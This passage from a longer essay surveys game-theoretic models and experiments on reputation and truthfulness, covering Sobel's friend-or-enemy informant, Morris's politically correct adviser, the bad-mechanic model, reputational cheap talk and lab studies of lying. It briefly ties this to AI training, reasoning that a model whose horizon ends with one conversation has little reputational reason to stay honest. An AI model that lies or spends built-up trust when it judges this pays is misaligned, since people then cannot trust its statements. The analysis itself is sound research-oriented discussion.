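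Unraveling can be very slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a model of learning to each student's choices and simulated 1,000 games. First-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent in the easy eight-round game, but overall cooperation soon fell below 10 percent in the other three versions.

Such experiments give the 1982 theory some support. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested it directly and found it predicted behavior well. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, unraveling sped up only a little. Players do seem to anticipate the end. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked people what they expected their partners to do. Their expectations were generally accurate, and they expected play to develop differently when a game had a known end.

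The collapse in the last round suggests that most of these students cooperated for the sake of future rounds, as the premise about human honesty predicts. But they were choosing moves in a game, without making promises or statements of fact. Someone who cheats a stranger in the last round of such a game may still be unwilling to lie to his face.

### A horizon of one

When a training episode ends with the conversation, the first meeting is also the last, which is the extreme case of a known end. A buyer will still buy on the seller's word at a final meeting if she thinks there is at least a one-third chance that he always tells the truth. An opportunistic seller can then earn 4 by lying to her about a bad item.

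## How is credibility built, and when does it pay to spend it?

An opportunist can profit from lying at the last meeting only if λ, the buyer's estimate of the chance that he never lies, is still high enough. This condition doesn't explain how he earns that reputation or why he would not lie earlier.

### Friend or enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who doesn't know whether her informant is a friend, who shares her interests and tells her the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are the opposite of hers. They interact over a series of periods, some much more important than others. In each period, the informant learns which of two states holds and sends her a report. She acts on the report to the extent that she trusts it, then finds out whether it was true.

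The receiver can't see the informant's motives, so she has to judge him by his record. A true report raises her estimate of the chance that he is a friend, but only if an enemy might have lied on that occasion. If she is sure that even an enemy would tell the truth about trifles, a hundred true reports about trifles don't change her estimate. Friends never lie in this model, so a single lie exposes an enemy, and she ignores him from then on.

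An enemy therefore has only one lie that can do damage, and he would like to save it for a period when the stakes are high and she trusts him. But if she expects every enemy to lie in that period, she will discount what she hears then, unless she already thinks he is probably a friend. So in equilibrium the enemy often has to randomize between telling the truth and lying. Morris (1997) describes telling the truth as investing in reputation and lying as exploiting it. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, summarize the outcome as partnerships that last until someone exploits their reputation.

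During the Second World War, the Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network that reported to Moscow by radio. They kept transmitting and at first sent accurate, even important, information, probably to keep Moscow's trust until they could use it for a deception at a key moment.

### Two meetings with the seller

To see how the randomizing works, suppose the seller and buyer meet exactly twice. The stakes double at the second meeting, so a sale earns him 8, and she gains 8 from a good item or loses 12 on a bad one. Neither discounts the future. She learns the quality of the first item before they meet again, whether or not she bought it. She starts with λ at 1/5, and if the seller isn't the honest type, he is an opportunist.

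In a single meeting with a λ of 1/5, there is no trade, because only about 56 percent of the items called good would be good and the buyer needs 60 percent. That requires a λ of at least one-third.

Adding a second meeting makes trade possible at the first. The buyer's threshold at the second meeting is still 1/3, because her gains and losses both double. At exactly 1/3, she is indifferent between buying and not buying.

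Now suppose the first item is bad. In equilibrium, an opportunist lies about it half the time and warns the buyer the other half. A warning can come from an honest seller (with probability 1/5) or an opportunist (4/5 × 1/2, or 2/5). Honest sellers therefore give one warning in three, so λ rises to 1/3 when the buyer hears one. At the second meeting she accepts a "good" report half the time. The table shows what an opportunist can expect.

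| First item and report | λ at the second meeting | Earned at the first | Expected at the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad item, "good" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bad item, "bad" | 1/3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Good item, "good" | 1/5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

He gains as much from lying as from warning, so he is willing to randomize. She is willing to buy at the first meeting because he now calls only two in five bad items good, so an item he calls good is good five times in seven. Her average gain there is 0.8.

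The rate of lying is stable only if opportunists lie half the time. If they lied more often, a warning would lift λ above 1/3 and guarantee a sale worth 8, so none would lie. If they lied less often, a warning would leave λ below 1/3 and earn nothing later, so all would lie.

In the last row of the table, the seller truthfully calls a good item good, and λ doesn't change, because an opportunist would have said the same. He gains credibility only from a statement that loses him a sale. A waiter does the same when he steers the first guest in a large party toward a cheaper starter and later recommends an expensive wine to everyone.

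The honest seller earns less than the opportunist, an average total of 3 against 4, because the buyer can't tell them apart. If his first item is good, he earns 4 at the first meeting and sells nothing at the second. If it is bad, he earns nothing at the first meeting. At the second, he sells only if the item is good and the buyer happens to accept his word, so that meeting earns him 2 on average.

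With λ at 1/5, a bigger prize at the second meeting doesn't make the opportunist more honest at the first. If the second sale were worth 40 to him, with her stakes in proportion, he would still lie about a bad first item half the time, but she would be warier, accepting his later "good" only one time in ten. If the second sale were worth only 2, he would lie more often, five times in six, and she would accept a "good" report at the first meeting only half the time.

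If λ starts at 1/2, nobody needs to randomize. The opportunist is always honest at the first meeting and always lies at the second. The buyer knows this but still buys at both meetings, because the chance that the seller is an honest type is high enough to justify the risk.

### A longer courtship

The honest stretch at the beginning gets longer when there are more meetings. Salonen and Wiberg work through an example with five meetings, in which a board fills a post one term at a time. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board per term. A more efficient candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he doesn't, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. If there were only one term, the board would choose the safe candidate.

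With five terms ahead, the board can appoint the efficient candidate for the first four. If he has other aims, he hides them for three terms, follows his own policy with probability 1/2 in the fourth, and follows it for certain in the fifth if reappointed. Good behavior in the fourth term raises the board's estimate of the probability that he shares its aims from 1/3 to 1/2. The board is then indifferent between reappointing him and not, and reappoints him with probability 1/2. Kreps and Wilson found the same structure in the chain-store game.

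The board can expect about 4.2 in total from this arrangement, compared with 2.5 from five terms of the safe candidate. If it knew that the efficient candidate had other aims, it would get only 2.5. The board is better off not knowing, because its doubt gives him a reason to behave well.

### When a false report might be a mistake

In these examples a lie is unmistakable, because the speaker knows the facts and the receiver later learns them. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to insiders whose information is unreliable. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) describes the insider as a financial journalist who may be compulsively honest, or may be willing to mislead readers to trade at their expense. When one of his tips goes wrong, readers can't tell whether he lied or was mistaken.

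Suppose the seller inspects each item and judges it correctly nine times in ten. The buyer starts with λ at 1/2 and believes that an opportunist lies about half the items he thinks are bad. If the seller calls an item good and it turns out bad, λ drops to about 15 percent. With perfect inspections, it would have dropped to 0 and stayed there. Here the seller can recover, because each warning that proves correct doubles the odds that he is honest. Three correct warnings bring λ to 59 percent, above the initial 50.

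The accidents that get an honest seller punished also make a liar harder to detect. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. They suggest that where truthfulness is hard to verify, the law may have to restrict trading by insiders. That would weaken the motive to lie, so honesty would depend less on the journalist's concern for his reputation.

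### What a good name is worth

Under the folk theorem, a patient seller could end up with almost any outcome, from honest trade to babbling. Slight uncertainty among buyers about his type can rule out most of these outcomes. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider the fixed behavior that a long-run player would most like to commit to. If opponents see any chance that the player is a type who always behaves that way, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player earns at least nearly as much as he would have earned by committing to it.

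In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) gives a short proof for a player who faces a series of one-time opponents, and the same reasoning applies to the seller. Suppose the quality of every item becomes public, no seller calls a good item bad, and buyers begin with λ at only 1/1,000. A buyer refuses an item the seller calls good only if she thinks he would lie about more than two-thirds of bad items. She then expects him to warn her about a bad item less than a third of the time, so if he does warn her about one, λ more than triples.

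Tripling λ six times raises it from 1/1,000 to 0.73, and buyers trust the seller anyway once it passes 1/3. A seller who always tells the truth therefore gives at most six warnings to buyers who distrust him. Half the items are bad, so he can expect to meet the last of these buyers within about twelve meetings and to miss sales worth 24. With δ at 0.99, a lifetime of honest trade is worth 200 to him, so he can expect to earn at least 176. An opportunist could copy him, so in any equilibrium the opportunist must also earn at least 176.

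This prediction is much firmer than the folk theorem's, but it covers only earnings. Wolitzky points out that the player need not follow the promised behavior in equilibrium. An opportunist might earn his 176 by being honest, or earn more by lying occasionally.

The guarantee also depends on what later buyers can see. Suppose an item's quality becomes known only if someone buys it, and an opportunist calls half his items good at random. If λ is below 1/5, a buyer who hears "good" still puts the chance that the item is good below 60 percent, so she refuses. Without a sale, nobody learns the item's quality, and the next buyer refuses for the same reason, so an honest seller can go forever without making a sale. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs adjusting when opponents can't tell one strategy from another by what they observe.

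A single buyer who stays for the whole relationship may suspect that the seller will behave well only until she begins to trust him, and a long record of honesty toward a distrustful buyer can't rule that out. Wolitzky describes several conditions that restore the guarantee in such cases, but without them it doesn't hold in general. The guarantee is therefore stronger for a shop with a public record than for two people who negotiate only with each other.

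### How a reputation wears out

Mathevet and colleagues studied how a sender with a reputation behaves from one period to the next. In one example, a health agency learns in each period whether the risk of infection is high. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency always wants them to. The public thinks the agency may be one that always reports high risk correctly and raises a false alarm in a fixed, fairly small share of low-risk periods. A single false alarm therefore doesn't show that the agency is opportunistic.

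In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, its conduct in low-risk periods depends on its reputation:

- When λ is very high, the agency raises a false alarm every time, and the public takes precautions anyway. Admitting to low risk would improve a reputation that has little left to gain.
- Over a middle range, the agency randomizes and the public still does as it advises. A false alarm lowers λ and an admission raises it, and the difference in future earnings just offsets what the agency gains from the alarm.
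- When λ is low, the agency raises as many false alarms as it can without making the advice worthless. The fall in λ is no longer enough of a deterrent, so false alarms must also lead to a less favorable equilibrium.

In the region where lying is certain, the liar gains more by exploiting its credibility than by preserving it. Mathevet and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a possible example, but only as an anecdote.

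As the agency becomes more patient, the middle range covers almost every level of reputation, and the rate of false alarms approaches the rate the agency would choose if it could commit to one in advance. If the risk is high in a quarter of periods, that rate is a false alarm in a third of the others. Half of all alarms are then false, and the public does no better by listening to the agency than by ignoring it, so a reputation can be valuable to the sender even when it is worth almost nothing to the receivers.

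These findings describe one equilibrium among many. They also depend on the assumptions that a better reputation is worth more and that it leads a patient agency to lie more often. Mathevet and colleagues made both assumptions after checking them by computer, though they found rare exceptions to the second.

Because the opportunistic agency raises more false alarms than the type it imitates, its reputation tends to drift downward. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that such a loss is general. If others see only noisy signs of what a player does, the player can't forever keep a reputation for conduct, such as honest trade, that would not be an equilibrium in a single encounter.

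This happens because, after years of good results, one bad result hardly changes anyone's opinion, so an occasional lie does almost no harm to the player's reputation. The lies add up, however, and observers eventually learn that the player is an opportunist. The player also can't simply resolve never to lie. If everyone expected an opportunist to be as honest as the honest type, results would not help observers tell the two apart, and in the simplest equilibria, where only λ matters, the opportunist would have no reason to be honest. For the same reason, the seller could not warn the buyer every time.

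Cripps and colleagues stress that the noise is essential. If every lie is detected, a reputation can last indefinitely, because the first lie would end it.

This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee because a player's total earnings depend mostly on roughly the first 1/(1 − δ) meetings, so a reputation that collapses long afterward reduces them only slightly. The collapse mainly hurts buyers who arrive late.

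Yet many old firms still seem to care about their names. Wolitzky reviews two explanations. One is that whoever runs the firm may change, as when a business gets a new owner, so customers never become certain whom they are dealing with. Even a small chance of this in each period restores the incentive to protect the firm's name. The other is that customers see only recent conduct. In one such model, the seller exploits customers whenever its visible record is clean, then gradually rebuilds their trust and exploits them again, so a clean recent record is a warning sign.

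### A reputation for keeping one's word

So far the honest type has followed a fixed rule about reporting facts. Negotiators also make promises, and the sensible promise depends on circumstances that only one side may know. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) examines a firm that announces what it will do before each customer decides whether to buy. An honest firm makes whatever announcement suits it but always follows through, while an opportunistic firm can do something other than what it announced. Later customers see whether the firm kept its word.

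In their example, good service costs the firm little on some days and too much on others. A firm known only for always giving good service would have to give it on expensive days too. A firm known for keeping its word could announce each morning which kind of day it was. If three days in four are cheap, the firm averages 0.5 in one equilibrium, but it would average 0.75 by giving good service only on cheap days if customers believed its announcements.

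Promising good service can itself look suspicious. If customers believe that mainly opportunists make this promise, an honest firm loses credibility by making it. The firm may then promise nothing, which confirms the customers' belief, and earn 0 no matter how patient it is.

A little uncertainty about what the firm is able to do removes this trap. Suppose on rare days the firm can give only good service, perhaps because an inspector is present, and on other rare days it can give only poor service, perhaps because its one contractor is ill. An honest firm must then sometimes promise good service, so customers can't assume that only opportunists make that promise. Each time the firm keeps a promise that customers doubted, its reputation rises, and a patient firm is sure of earning close to 0.75. Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to a seller who observes a product's quality and reports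 it. The result therefore covers statements of fact as well as promises, if buyers think an honest seller might sometimes have to make any of the possible reports.

### Senders who wait for the important moment

Between 2007 and 2019, economists in Paris tested whether people build trust in order to spend it. They ran a version of Sobel's game with 417 subjects, most of them undergraduates. In each of 20 periods, a sender saw whether the state was 0 or 1 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then picked a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the state, and learned the state afterward. Human senders earned more the further the receiver's number was from the state. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

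One strategy is to build credibility by telling the truth four times, then lie in the fifth period. Among human senders, 28 percent did this, compared with 14 percent predicted in equilibrium and about 3 percent expected if senders flipped a coin each time. In equilibrium, these senders would earn no more than the others because receivers would be wary. In practice, they averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner.

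Receivers trusted the fifth message too much. After four true messages, the chance of a lie in the fifth period was about one half, because the humans following this plan slightly outnumbered the computers. On average, receivers chose a number only about 0.29 away from the message, which would have been right if the chance of a lie were 29 percent. In equilibrium that chance jumps from about 8 percent in the fourth period to about 35 percent in the fifth, so receivers should have become more cautious, but their average caution barely changed.

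The economists think many receivers reasoned from an overall rate. They had learned beforehand that human senders lie in half of all periods. A receiver who applies this rate to every period will conclude, after four true messages, that there is an 80 percent chance the sender is a computer and only a 10 percent chance the next message is a lie. The mistake is to treat the sender's past honesty as a habit when it was preparation for the fifth period. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 57 percent grew more trusting through the fifth period. Another 24 percent grew more trusting through the fourth period but became less trusting in the fifth, and they earned more.

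The experiment's design limits what we can infer from the 28 percent. Human senders had to send between 9 and 11 false messages over the 20 periods, so they could choose only when to lie. In a shorter version that ended after the fifth period and had no quota, only 5 percent followed the plan, well below the equilibrium rate, and the economists had no good explanation for this. When the fifth period counted ten times as much as the others, the share fell to 19 percent, although the equilibrium rate rises to 18 percent. The experiment is stronger evidence that receivers misjudge a clean record than that senders behave like the enemy in Sobel's model.

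Receivers also learned from being fooled. When they knew from the start that senders gained from their errors, the plan worked well for senders in the first two games but gave them no clear advantage after that. In the main version, where nobody told receivers this, 30 percent of those who had already met such a sender became more cautious in the fifth period of their last two games, compared with 3 percent of those who hadn't.

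## Can concern for reputation make a speaker less honest?

In Sobel's model, and in the examples with the seller, the honest type tells the truth by assumption, and only the opportunist thinks about reputation. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) lets the honest adviser choose what to say. She wants her listener to decide well, but she also wants him to keep listening to her, and this second wish can lead her to lie.

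Morris begins with a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, a policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken. If she never expected to give advice again, she would have no such reason to lie.

### An adviser who might have stock to unload

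In another of Morris's settings for the model, an investor consults an adviser about an asset that is equally likely to rise or fall. The adviser gets a private signal about the asset, which in this example is right three times in four, and tells him "rise" or "fall". The investor then chooses how much to invest, from 0 to 1. His loss is the square of the distance between his choice and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, so his best choice is the probability he gives to a rise. He then sees what the asset did, revises his opinion of the adviser, and consults her once more about a new asset.

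The investor thinks there is an even chance that the adviser is good, meaning that she shares his aims exactly. Otherwise she is biased and wants him to invest as much as possible whatever the facts, perhaps because she has surplus stock to sell. Her reputation, λ, is the probability he assigns to her being good.

At the second meeting, neither kind of adviser has a reason to protect her reputation. If the investor listens at all, a good adviser reports her signal and a biased one says "rise". The more he trusts her, the more he invests when he hears "rise", so both kinds want to reach the second meeting with a high λ.

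Suppose that at the first meeting a good adviser reports her signal, while a biased one always says "rise", as she will if the two decisions matter equally to her. If the asset does rise, the chance that a good adviser predicted it is 3/4, and a biased one certainly did. The investor therefore lowers the probability that the adviser is good from 1/2 to 3/7, even though her advice was right.

| What the adviser said | λ if the asset rises | λ if the asset falls |
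|---|---|---|
| "Rise" | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| "Fall" | 1 | 1 |

Morris proves that saying "rise" lowers the adviser's reputation, whether or not the asset rises, in every equilibrium where the first message carries information. This is because biased advisers say "rise" more often than good ones. If they didn't, saying it would not hurt their reputations, and they would all start saying it.

A good adviser whose signal points to a rise wants the investor to choose 3/4. If she tells him the truth, he chooses about 0.58, because he allows for possible bias. If she says "fall", he chooses 1/4, which adds about 0.22 to his expected loss. But he will then trust her completely at the second meeting, and will choose 0.75 if she says "rise", instead of the 0.57 or 0.53 he would choose had she told the truth the first time. With equal stakes at both meetings, that extra trust reduces his expected loss by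 only about 0.02, so she tells the truth. If the second decision matters more than about twelve times as much as the first, she does better to lie. She does so for the investor's sake, since she cares only about his losses.

### Why the lie defeats itself

The investor can work out that good advisers sometimes say "fall" when they expect a rise, and so treats "rise" as stronger evidence of bias and weaker evidence about the asset. A good adviser who expects a rise then does less harm by saying "fall" instead. A biased adviser also gains less by saying "rise", because the investor hardly responds to it and it damages her reputation more, so she too starts saying "fall". As the two kinds of adviser come to talk alike, the investor learns less about both the asset and the advisers. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first meeting has only babbling equilibria,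 in which the investor learns nothing from the advice.

This complete loss of information is certain only when the present decision matters much less than the later one. But a longer relationship does not reliably keep an adviser honest. Morris gives an example with endless meetings in which even an extremely patient good adviser would sometimes want to lie.

Would the investor be better off if he couldn't learn from the first meeting? Morris distinguishes three effects of letting him do so:

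- The *discipline effect* is that a biased adviser may give less biased advice to protect her reputation. If the second decision matters ten times as much to her as the first, and her reputation is middling, she will sometimes report a "fall" signal truthfully.
- The *sorting effect* is that the investor learns which kind of adviser he has, and so how far to trust her next time.
- The *political correctness effect* is that a good adviser may lie to avoid looking biased.

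Discipline and sorting help the investor, and political correctness hurts him. Any of the three can outweigh the others. If a good adviser would tell the truth at both meetings anyway, the investor can only gain from learning about her. If the first meeting is babbling, where her words carry no information, he loses her advice and learns nothing about her.

### The mechanic who won't replace an engine

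In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a case in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. A mechanic serves a series of motorists, each of whom comes once. Every car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is 4 from the right repair, −6 from the wrong one and 0 from staying away. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as his customer. A bad one replaces every engine. Motorists know which repairs he has made before, but not which repairs the cars needed.

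If everyone knew that the mechanic was good, he would make the right repair every time and motorists would always hire him. Suppose instead that motorists think there is a 1 percent chance that he is bad. A good mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad, and a single tune-up proves that he is good.

If motorists expect good mechanics to be honest, they hire a mechanic as long as the chance that he is bad is at most 80 percent. Eight replacements in a row from the start raise that chance to 72 percent, and a ninth raises it to 84 percent, after which nobody hires him.

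Suppose a good mechanic's first eight jobs were all engine replacements, and his ninth customer needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gets 4 and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he gets −6 but restores his reputation, and every later customer is worth 4 to him. He prefers the tune-up if δ is above 5/7.

The ninth motorist can foresee this. A good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and a bad one will replace the engine whatever it needs. Either way she loses 1 on average, so she stays away. That means the eighth replacement ends the mechanic's career, so he faces the same temptation after seven. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, so even the first doesn't hire him. An honest mechanic would start with eight replacements only once in 256 careers, but that possibility is enough to stop all trade.

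This version, from Wolitzky's *Reputation in Markets* (2024), assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, the good mechanic may get some work, but Ely and Välimäki proved that his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) examines which features produce this collapse. Customers must be free to stay away, and any behavior that would attract them must carry some risk of looking like bad conduct. In the mechanic's case, letting later motorists see whether earlier repairs worked prevents the collapse only if that information is perfectly accurate.

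Several things can prevent this loss. If the chance that the mechanic is always honest is above 1/5, motorists hire him even if they expect every other kind of mechanic to make the same repair every time. A smaller chance can also be enough, but only if it is large compared with the chance that he is bad. He could also give a customer enough money to make even careless repairs worth her while, since the bad mechanic in this model never gives customers money. Ely and Välimäki showed that the parties can also avoid the loss if the customers have long-run interests. A one-time motorist won't risk a bad repair to find out what kind of mechanic he is, since only later motorists would benefit.

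### Experts who want to look well informed

Morris's adviser and the mechanic worry about seeming to have bad motives. Professional forecasters have no bad motives to hide, but they want to seem competent. Keane and Runkle argued in 1998 that because analysts' livelihoods depend on accuracy, their published forecasts reflect what they really expect.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show why this doesn't follow. In their model, an expert gets a private signal, which is more reliable if she is able, though at first she doesn't know her own ability. She makes a report, and an evaluator judges her ability by comparing the report with what happens. She cares only about that judgment.

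Suppose a weather forecaster's private signal is right 70 percent of the time on average, and everyone knows that the chance of rain is 80 percent. Her signal points to dry weather, but given both facts, the chance of rain is still about 63 percent. An evaluator who expects her to report her signals honestly will think better of her if her forecast turns out to be right, so she says "rain". With only two possible signals, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the prior chance of rain is between 30 and 70 percent, because outside that range the prior is a better guide than her signal.

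Her listeners lose information even though rain was more likely. If they had known her signal, they would have put the chance of rain at 63 percent after "dry" and 90 percent after "rain". A forecaster who says "rain" after either signal hides that difference from people deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that fully honest reporting is almost never an equilibrium when signals can take many values. In their main examples, an expert whom the evaluator believes to be honest shades her report toward what people already expect, because an extreme forecast suggests a poor signal. Evaluators who understand this adjust for the shading, and the forecasts become vague. In the version they analyzed in *Professional Advice* (1999), the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, so the expert can credibly say which way her evidence points but not how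 strongly.

Experts who know their own ability still lean toward the expected answer if the evaluator expects them to report their signals, but more able experts do so less. If the evaluator expects them to report their overall beliefs, they exaggerate, because able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

### Crystal balls in the laboratory

This theory is hard to test on real forecasters because researchers seldom know what a forecaster privately believed. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem with colored balls. Each ball had a visible shell and a hidden core, each of which was either blue or orange. The shell and core always matched in an informative urn, but their colors were unrelated in an uninformative one.

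A participant in the role of reporter saw the shell of a ball but didn't know which urn the ball came from. The reporter reported a color to an evaluator. Reporters had to tell the truth about a blue shell but could call an orange shell blue. The evaluator saw the ball's core and estimated the chance that the urn was informative, and the reporter earned more the higher that estimate was. The main version had 94 participants, who played 64 rounds with changing partners.

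In some rounds six in ten cores were blue, and in others eight in ten. When six in ten are blue, an orange shell means the core is probably orange, so an honest report will probably match the core. When eight in ten are blue, the core is probably blue even if the shell is orange, so a reporter does better by saying "blue". The table gives results for the second half of play at each setting, by which time participants had experience.

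| | Six blue cores in ten | Eight blue cores in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a blue core after an orange shell | 33% | 57% |
| Can honesty be an equilibrium? | Yes | No |
| Reporters planning to be honest, human evaluators | 49% | 37% |
| The same, with computers that trusted every report | 66% | 34% |

As the theory predicts, reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain. But about half the plans were dishonest even when honesty could be an equilibrium and paid slightly better. Trust made a difference. When a separate group of 47 reporters faced computers programmed to believe them, most of their plans in the more uncertain setting were honest.

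Reporters also departed from the theory in the other direction. With eight blue cores, 37 percent of plans were honest, even though lying raised the evaluator's estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. About 30 percent of reporters were mostly honest in both settings, 41 percent mostly misreported in both, and only 15 percent switched as the theory predicts. Meloso and colleagues suggest that the honest group disliked lying. In an earlier version of the paper, they emphasized how many reports were truthful when lying would have helped the reporter, but in the final version they emphasized how common misreporting was.

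When eight cores in ten were blue and a report of "blue" turned out to be wrong, evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 30 percent on average. Given how often reporters lied, the correct figure was 44 percent. Their behavior fits a rule of treating accurate reports as honest and inaccurate ones as lies. This mistake made lying less profitable, but not by enough to make honesty the better choice in that setting.

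### When reputation rewards the truth

A speaker builds a good reputation by doing whatever the audience takes for honesty or skill. The prospect of another meeting can make an opportunistic seller honest, but it can also make a well-meaning adviser lie who would have told the truth in a single meeting. The premise that future dealings keep negotiators truthful therefore holds only if telling the truth also makes a speaker look honest. Adding a reputation to a training score wouldn't guarantee that condition.

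The effect of reputation on honesty depends heavily on what the listener can check. If the adviser's signals were always right, the investor could treat any wrong forecast as proof of bias, and an adviser who cared enough about the future would tell him the truth. The same would be true if she could prove afterward what her signal had been. This reasoning applies to the seller in the earlier examples, because he knows each item's quality and the buyer later finds it out. It doesn't apply to an adviser judging from imperfect evidence or a negotiator whose lies nobody can expose.

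The effect of reputation also depends on how listeners expect dishonest speakers to lie. Morris's problem arises because biased advisers all push in one known direction, so listeners suspect any adviser who says "rise". In Sobel's model, an enemy wants the listener to be wrong and lies in both directions, so a friend loses no reputation by telling the truth. A good adviser who dislikes lying for its own sake, as some of the reporters in the experiment seem to have done, is also more likely to stay honest when the truth would hurt his reputation.

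In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends that evaluators judge experts by how accurate they turn out to be, rather than by the advice itself. This helps when the outcome is uncertain. But when eight cores in ten are blue, a reporter who wants to be accurate should say "blue" whatever the shell looks like. The experiment paid its evaluators differently. They stated a probability, and the payment rule made their true estimate the best answer. A forecaster paid this way could put the chance of rain at 63 percent and lose nothing by admitting that her own signal had pointed to a dry day.

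## How truthful are human negotiators, and is reputation the reason?

The argument about training assumes that people mostly negotiate truthfully, and that they do so because they expect to deal with each other again. Experimenters can test both claims by giving people a reason to lie and controlling whether they will meet again.

### How often negotiators lie

Sometimes both sides of a negotiation want the same thing on one issue. A house buyer who wants an early closing date, and learns that the seller does too, can pretend to prefer a late one and then "give way" in return for a lower price. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found this trick in 28 percent of the simulated negotiations they studied. Some negotiators stated a false preference, while others kept quiet when the other side happened to offer what they wanted. O'Connor and Carnevale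 report that the trick led to favorable outcomes for those who used it.

Silence is harder to keep up when the other side asks. Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, studied how direct questions affect people with damaging information, such as a business owner who knows that vital equipment needs replacing. John (2016), in *How to Negotiate with a Liar*, reports that none of the negotiators volunteered the information, but when the other side asked, 61 percent disclosed it and 39 percent lied. The question therefore cut deception from 100 percent to 39 percent if silence counts as deception, but may have increased it if only false statements count, because people who would have said nothing now had to choose between disclosing and lying.

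Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) point out in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* that these were scenario studies, so the rates may not carry over exactly to real deals. In their own experiments, which included face-to-face job recruitment meetings, people admitted more when a question presupposed a problem, as in "How noisy are the neighbors?", than when it presupposed there was none or simply asked how the neighbors were. The people questioned took someone who presupposed a problem to be better informed and more likely to press the point.

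*Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) reports an experiment in which business students bargained for money. In each of four rounds, one student, the proposer, offered another, the responder, a share of a pot worth between $13 and $47. If the responder refused, the proposer got nothing and the responder got a small fallback payment. Both could send messages, so a proposer could understate the pot and a responder could overstate the fallback.

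Proposers and responders each used deception in about 14 percent of their chances to do so. Of the proposers' 60 deceptions, 48 were outright lies, while responders more often misled without stating a false figure. The average is low partly because it includes pairs in which the other side already knew the amount. Of the 74 proposers whose partners didn't know the size of the pot, 25 used deception at least once in the first two rounds.

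These rates are hard to combine because some are shares of people, some of statements and some of whole negotiations. John estimates, based on studies from 1999 and 2005, that roughly half of people making deals will lie when they have both a motive and an opportunity.

How honest negotiators are depends a lot on the subject. *Fifty Shades of Deception* (Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer, 2018) reviews research showing that people find it more acceptable to misstate the lowest price they would take than to misstate a fact about the goods. They also judge silence less harshly than paltering (misleading someone with true statements), and paltering less harshly than a false statement. Thompson, in *Negotiation Tips*, estimates that negotiators' claims that an offer is final are untrue about 90 percent of the time.

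Negotiators can therefore fairly be called mostly truthful about facts, though only by a modest margin when someone asks about a fact that hurts them. That description is a poor fit for what they say about their limits, and it doesn't cover what they leave out.

### Honesty with no future

If people were honest mainly because they expected to deal with each other again, they would lie freely in a one-off, anonymous situation where nobody could find out. Economists have tested this many times. In one common test, participants each roll a die in private and report the number, and higher numbers pay more. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but each number should come up about one time in six, so an excess of high reports shows how much the group lied.

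Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 such studies in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Tergiman and Villeval (2019), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, summarize the pattern: some people don't lie at all, most liars claim less than the maximum, and higher stakes don't necessarily produce bigger lies.

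Someone who rolls a 1 and reports a 4 has lied, but has also passed up the money for reporting a 6. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people dislike both lying and looking like liars, even to an experimenter they will never see again, and a report of 4 invites less suspicion than a report of 6.

Lies about dice cost other participants nothing, whereas a seller's lie hurts the buyer. Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) tested lies that hurt another participant. A sender knew which of two options would pay the receiver more. The receiver picked an option knowing only what the sender had told him, and never learned what the other would have paid.

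| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

The senders had no later dealings to protect and no chance of being found out, yet about half of them told the truth even when a lie could bring them $10. They also cared about the receiver's loss, since they lied less when the same gain cost the receiver more. But Sutter later showed that some senders in games of this kind tell the truth in order to deceive, because they expect the receiver not to believe them.

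Many people evidently don't behave like the one-time seller in the earlier example, who calls every bad item good if the buyer believes him.

### The same partner, round after round

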